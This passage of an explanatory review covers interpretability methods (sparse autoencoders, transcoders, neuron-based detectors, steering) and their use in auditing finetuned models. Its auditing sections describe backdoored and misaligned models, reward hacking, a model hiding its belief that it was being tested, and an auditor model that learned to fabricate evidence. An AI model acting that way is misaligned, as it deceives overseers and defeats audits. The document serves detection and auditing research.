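Sparse autoencoders can also pass some tests without having learned the network's features. Madsen and colleagues report that in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, another 2026 paper led by Korznikov, random versions matched trained ones on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well a few features detect a known property, such as the language of a text. Causal editing measures whether changing a few features changes the network's output as intended.

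A likely reason is the size of the dictionaries. Among thousands of random directions, a few will probably line up roughly with almost any property, much as Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts carried information about digits. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training has found the units the network itself uses, though the trained features may still be meaningful.

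### Testing dictionaries against known units

Direct evidence requires a network whose units are already known. Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer partly to provide one, since each of its active neurons adds a known vector to its layer's output. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, both with the ideal settings of 8,192 features and eight active at a time.

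For each real neuron, they found the dictionary vector with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then averaged these maximum similarities over all the neurons.

| Dictionary | Average similarity to the real vectors | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.465 | 0.038 |

The closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would typically score about 0.24, so both methods found real structure. But a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and 0.465 to about 62 degrees. On average, neither method recovered the layer's vectors accurately, even with the right number of features and the right sparsity.

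The autoencoder's poor result is surprising because it had the easier task. It only had to reconstruct the layer's output from that same output, and it could represent the correct solution. The transcoder had to predict the output from the layer's input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations using convenient directions that play no part in the computation, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does to every input.

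The transcoder's formula matches the Sparse Transformer's own layers, which could have given it an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with four and 16 active features and with two other ways of choosing which features stay active. In all of these versions, the transcoder's similarity was at least 1.5 times the autoencoder's. With four active features, for example, the transcoder scored 0.661 and the autoencoder 0.378.

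This comparison separates the two methods far more clearly than the readability judgements of Dunefsky and colleagues, in which transcoder features did only slightly better. Features can evidently look almost equally meaningful to people yet differ greatly in how well they match a network's real units. However, the known units come from a small model trained on children's stories, and an ordinary dense layer may have no such list of sparse vectors to recover.

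### What each design guarantees

In their survey, Gao and colleagues credit intrinsic designs with "structural fidelity", meaning that a model's explanation directly matches its behaviour, but each design guarantees this match only for certain questions.

| Design | True by construction | Needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model or rule list | How the output changes with each input | Whether the predictions are right about the world |
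| Strict bottleneck with rounded concepts | The answer depends only on the concept values | What information the values carry, and how the network chose them |
| Steerling | What each concept adds to a token's score | Leakage, and the effect of changes in earlier layers |
| ParityTransformer | Each MLP receives only its active features | What the features mean, and what the MLP does with them |
| Weight-sparse model | Nothing passes directly along a zero weight | Whether a pruned circuit works as the full model does |
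| Ordinary neurons | What each neuron adds to the residual stream | Its description, and how later layers use it |
| Feature dictionary | How the dictionary computes its own output | Whether the network computes in the same way |

Only additive models and rule lists guarantee that the readable part produces the behaviour all the way from input to output in every case. Hybrid rule sets guarantee this only for the cases their rules decide. Steerling's exact sum shows which concepts raised a token's score, but not why the model activated those concepts. Weight sparsity covers much more of the network, but it guarantees only which direct connections are absent.

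For everything else, a good test involves inputs or interventions that were not used to find the explanation, such as the same-gender prompts for the pronoun circuits.

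## What a partial reading can be used for

A reading that passes such tests can still be useless if an easier method does the same job. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that many of the expected benefits of dictionary features had not yet appeared. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. On this view, a partial reading has to help someone do a task better than they could without it.

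### Detecting harmful text

The simplest way to find harmful text is to look for words on a list. A similarity search turns each text and a description of the harm into vectors, then picks the texts whose vectors are closest to the description's. A trained classifier needs labelled examples, which the other two methods don't, but it can learn patterns that nobody thought to write down.

Shone and Dunlap tested how well neurons in open-weight models detect harm, compared with keyword search, similarity search and trained classifiers. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each kind of harm, using the passages that most activate a neuron, its automatically generated description and the concepts its output vector promotes. The chosen neurons' activations then served as the detector, with no training. These detectors generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually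 did less well than the trained classifiers.

Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labeled examples, as in the first days of a new kind of scam. Once someone has collected them, a classifier is usually better, and its developer does not need to know what any unit means. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes trained probes of this kind, which detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score.

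Neurons can also be good inputs for a trained detector. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns from Frozen MLLM Neurons* (2026) compares detectors fitted to three kinds of internal signal, in three models that handle both images and text. Neurons did best in every comparison. They beat the residual stream by 1.4 to 2.3 points of AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On XD-Violence, a violence-detection benchmark, they raised average precision by 4.5 to 6.7 points. These results suggest that neurons hold the information in a convenient form, but a fitted detector doesn't require anyone to be able to interpret them.

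A detector inside the model can also act earlier than one that reads the output. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the activations of "safety neurons" to predict whether a response will be harmful before the model has written any of it.

### Finding hidden behaviour in a finetuned model

Finetuning (further training of a finished model) can add a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points to more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individuals, and whoever removed the refusals could have added a backdoor at the same time.

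People usually look for hidden behaviour by talking to the model, and developers increasingly have another language model do this over many conversations. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained such an auditor on models with secret instructions. When the auditor was rewarded for alarming results or for identifying the planted behaviour, it learned to fabricate evidence or to announce conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared pairs of investigations and half of the training used models with nothing to hide. Trained this way, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

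An auditor who relies on conversation can miss a backdoor, because the model seems normal unless the auditor happens on the trigger. Rosu and Wang also cite a recent benchmark on which current auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

Shone and Dunlap start from the weights instead. Finetuning begins with a trained network, so an auditor can compare each neuron in the new model with its counterpart in the old one. If a neuron for the word "harvest" has changed far more than similar neurons, the auditor can try the word in conversation as a possible trigger. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that finetuning reuses functions neurons learned in the original training, which would explain why descriptions of the old neurons are still informative about the new ones.

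Shone and Dunlap tested the method on models that researchers had deliberately given one of three problems. Some had backdoors, and others had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. The rest had acquired their problem through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. The method identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor find that behaviour. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

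This kind of audit requires the original model for comparison. A company checking its own finetuning has the original, and so does anyone checking an altered version of a public model. But the comparison cannot reveal a problem that was already in the original.

Auditors can also compare activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews several "lenses" that translate a vector inside the network into words. The oldest, the logit lens, multiplies the vector by the output weights, as if the network had already reached its last layer. This is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models. The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap use for neurons, instead estimates how the vector would affect the output after passing through the remaining layers:

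effect on the output ≈ J × vector

where J is a matrix of derivatives, each giving the change in one output number per small change in one entry of the vector. When researchers applied the J-lens to a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system, the words it produced included "reward" and "bias". For a model disposed to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". Such words tell an auditor what kind of misconduct to test for, though not when it will happen.

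### Changing what a model does

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. In Steerling, Madsen and colleagues use the fixed vector that the model learned for each concept. They shorten or lengthen it to a length of 1, which gives a direction *e*, and add it to the hidden state at every blank position:

h ← h + γe

They repeat this at a chosen layer and every layer after it, so that the change builds up before it reaches the concept module. A positive γ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

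The same γ would affect some concepts much more than others, because their directions match the output weights to different degrees. Madsen and colleagues therefore choose a target τ for the largest rise in any token's logit and set

γ = τ / (largest value of e · W_y over all tokens y)

If τ is 5, a concept whose direction raises its strongest token by 0.5 gets a γ of 10, and one that raises its strongest token by 0.25 gets a γ of 20. The calculation covers only the direct effect of one addition, so two concepts can still behave differently at the same τ because of additions at several layers and the later layers' responses to them.

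Weakening a concept is harder than strengthening it. The obvious method is to subtract the concept's contribution from every logit, but some of these contributions are negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the logit. When Madsen and colleagues did this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their solution is to subtract only the positive contributions:

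new logit = old logit − s × ReLU(e · W_y)

where s sets the strength. The next table gives an invented example with s = 5.

| Token | e · W_y | Old logit | After plain subtraction | After gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "journal" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "garden" | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "problem" | −0.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Plain subtraction makes "problem" the most likely of the three, although nothing in the text has made it more suitable. The gated version lowers only "journal", but by the same amount in every context, including a sentence about someone's diary. Madsen and colleagues also push the hidden state away from the concept. The gate does not apply to that push, which could still make unrelated tokens somewhat more likely.

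Many concepts responded to pushes at earlier layers only after Guide Labs trained Steerling further for this. Even when a push activates a concept, the resulting text still has to express the concept and make sense.

Madsen and colleagues write that this kind of control "is not possible in other existing models", because researchers normally have to estimate a concept's direction from activations. Shone and Dunlap's results weaken that claim. A neuron's output vector is also one of the model's own parameters, so researchers don't have to estimate it. In their tests, these vectors steered ordinary models about as well as trained methods did. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. Steerling's remaining advantage is its list of named concepts. Someone who wants less text about publishing can look up that concept, whereas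 with an ordinary model they first have to find suitable neurons.

Even a correctly labelled unit may have other effects. The neurons that *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* identifies as important for safety overlap heavily with those important for helpfulness. Setting the shared neurons to the pattern that suits helpfulness made the models less safe, and setting them to the pattern that suits safety made the models less helpful.

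A direction that is good for detection may be useless for control. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of their directions came from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone who already knows the trigger has little need for it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A convincing steering result therefore needs a comparison with random directions and a check of the model's written answers.

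### Helping people understand predictions

Most of these tasks don't require a person to understand the model, since a program can choose the neurons and an agent can run the audit. Readable models for medicine or credit, by contrast, are meant to help a doctor or loan officer follow a particular prediction.

The survey by Wang and colleagues is one of the few direct tests of how people react to a partly opaque explanation. Participants apparently preferred a PIE model with a short explanation and a 10 per cent opaque part to a fully explained but longer linear model with 14 inputs, though the ratings differed only slightly. Those who disliked the PIE model with a 40 per cent opaque part complained that the unexplained part was too large, and one participant called it "vague and not as trustworthy" as the others. Each participant saw either this model or the linear one, chosen at random,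 so the comparison between the two is less certain.

The result supports leaving only a small part of a model opaque. On Wang and colleagues' energy data, the opaque trees accounted for 80 per cent of the variation that the model explained. People would probably find such a model harder to accept than any in the survey, although the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 80 per cent describes a whole data set and the survey's percentages describe single predictions.

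Ratings are also weak evidence of whether people use an explanation well. A participant might rate a model as easy to understand because they overlooked the opaque part. Researchers could instead ask people to predict how the output would change if one input changed, which is Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation test. If the opaque part contained an interaction involving that input, people who relied on the readable curves alone would get the answer wrong, and their confidence would show whether they had noticed the gap. A better test would measure whether doctors make fewer mistakes with the partly readable model than with a black box. Koh and colleagues came close to this with x-rays, but they replaced the radiologist with a program that copied the correct labels.

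### Behaviour outside the texts examined

Safety researchers care most about behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and a description that works on familiar text may fail there. For such cases, testingthewaters proposes checking whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, reading the prompt.

What a unit seems to mean can depend on the texts used to study it. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons researchers abandoned neurons, citing a 2021 finding that explanations change with the data set. inneratom-ai found a related effect in mixture-of-experts models, whose neurons look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. Besides nonsense and malicious prompts, testingthewaters suggests testing neuron descriptions on "glitch tokens" (odd strings that make some models behave erratically), system prompts, and the documents that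 developers use to shape a model's character. Training may have given the prompts and documents special weight.

In tests by Tigges and colleagues, neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3 per cent, and descriptions also predicted these activations best. So someone who reads only the strong activations usually reads the ones that matter most. But "usually" here refers to the texts in the sample. If a model writes sabotaged code on one prompt in 100,000, a description that was wrong on all of those prompts and right on the rest would still be 99.999 per cent accurate.

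A partial reading may be enough for an auditor, however, because it can suggest what to look for, and the auditor can then check the suggestion by running the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. Because training rewarded accurate rebuilding and did not directly reward true descriptions, they checked important findings with other methods. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, AI agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without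 seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

A partial reading can help an auditor find a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor has one of 10,000 possible triggers, and a reading of the neurons produces a shortlist of 50 that includes the right one 60 per cent of the time. An auditor who instead tried 50 triggers at random would find the right one 0.5 per cent of the time.

The same reading is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. If the auditor thought at first that there was a 10 per cent chance of a backdoor, an unsuccessful search of the shortlist would lower it only to

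(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4 per cent

If the descriptions covered the trigger's kind of text badly, so that the shortlist included the trigger only 10 per cent of the time, the chance would still be about 9 per cent after the search.
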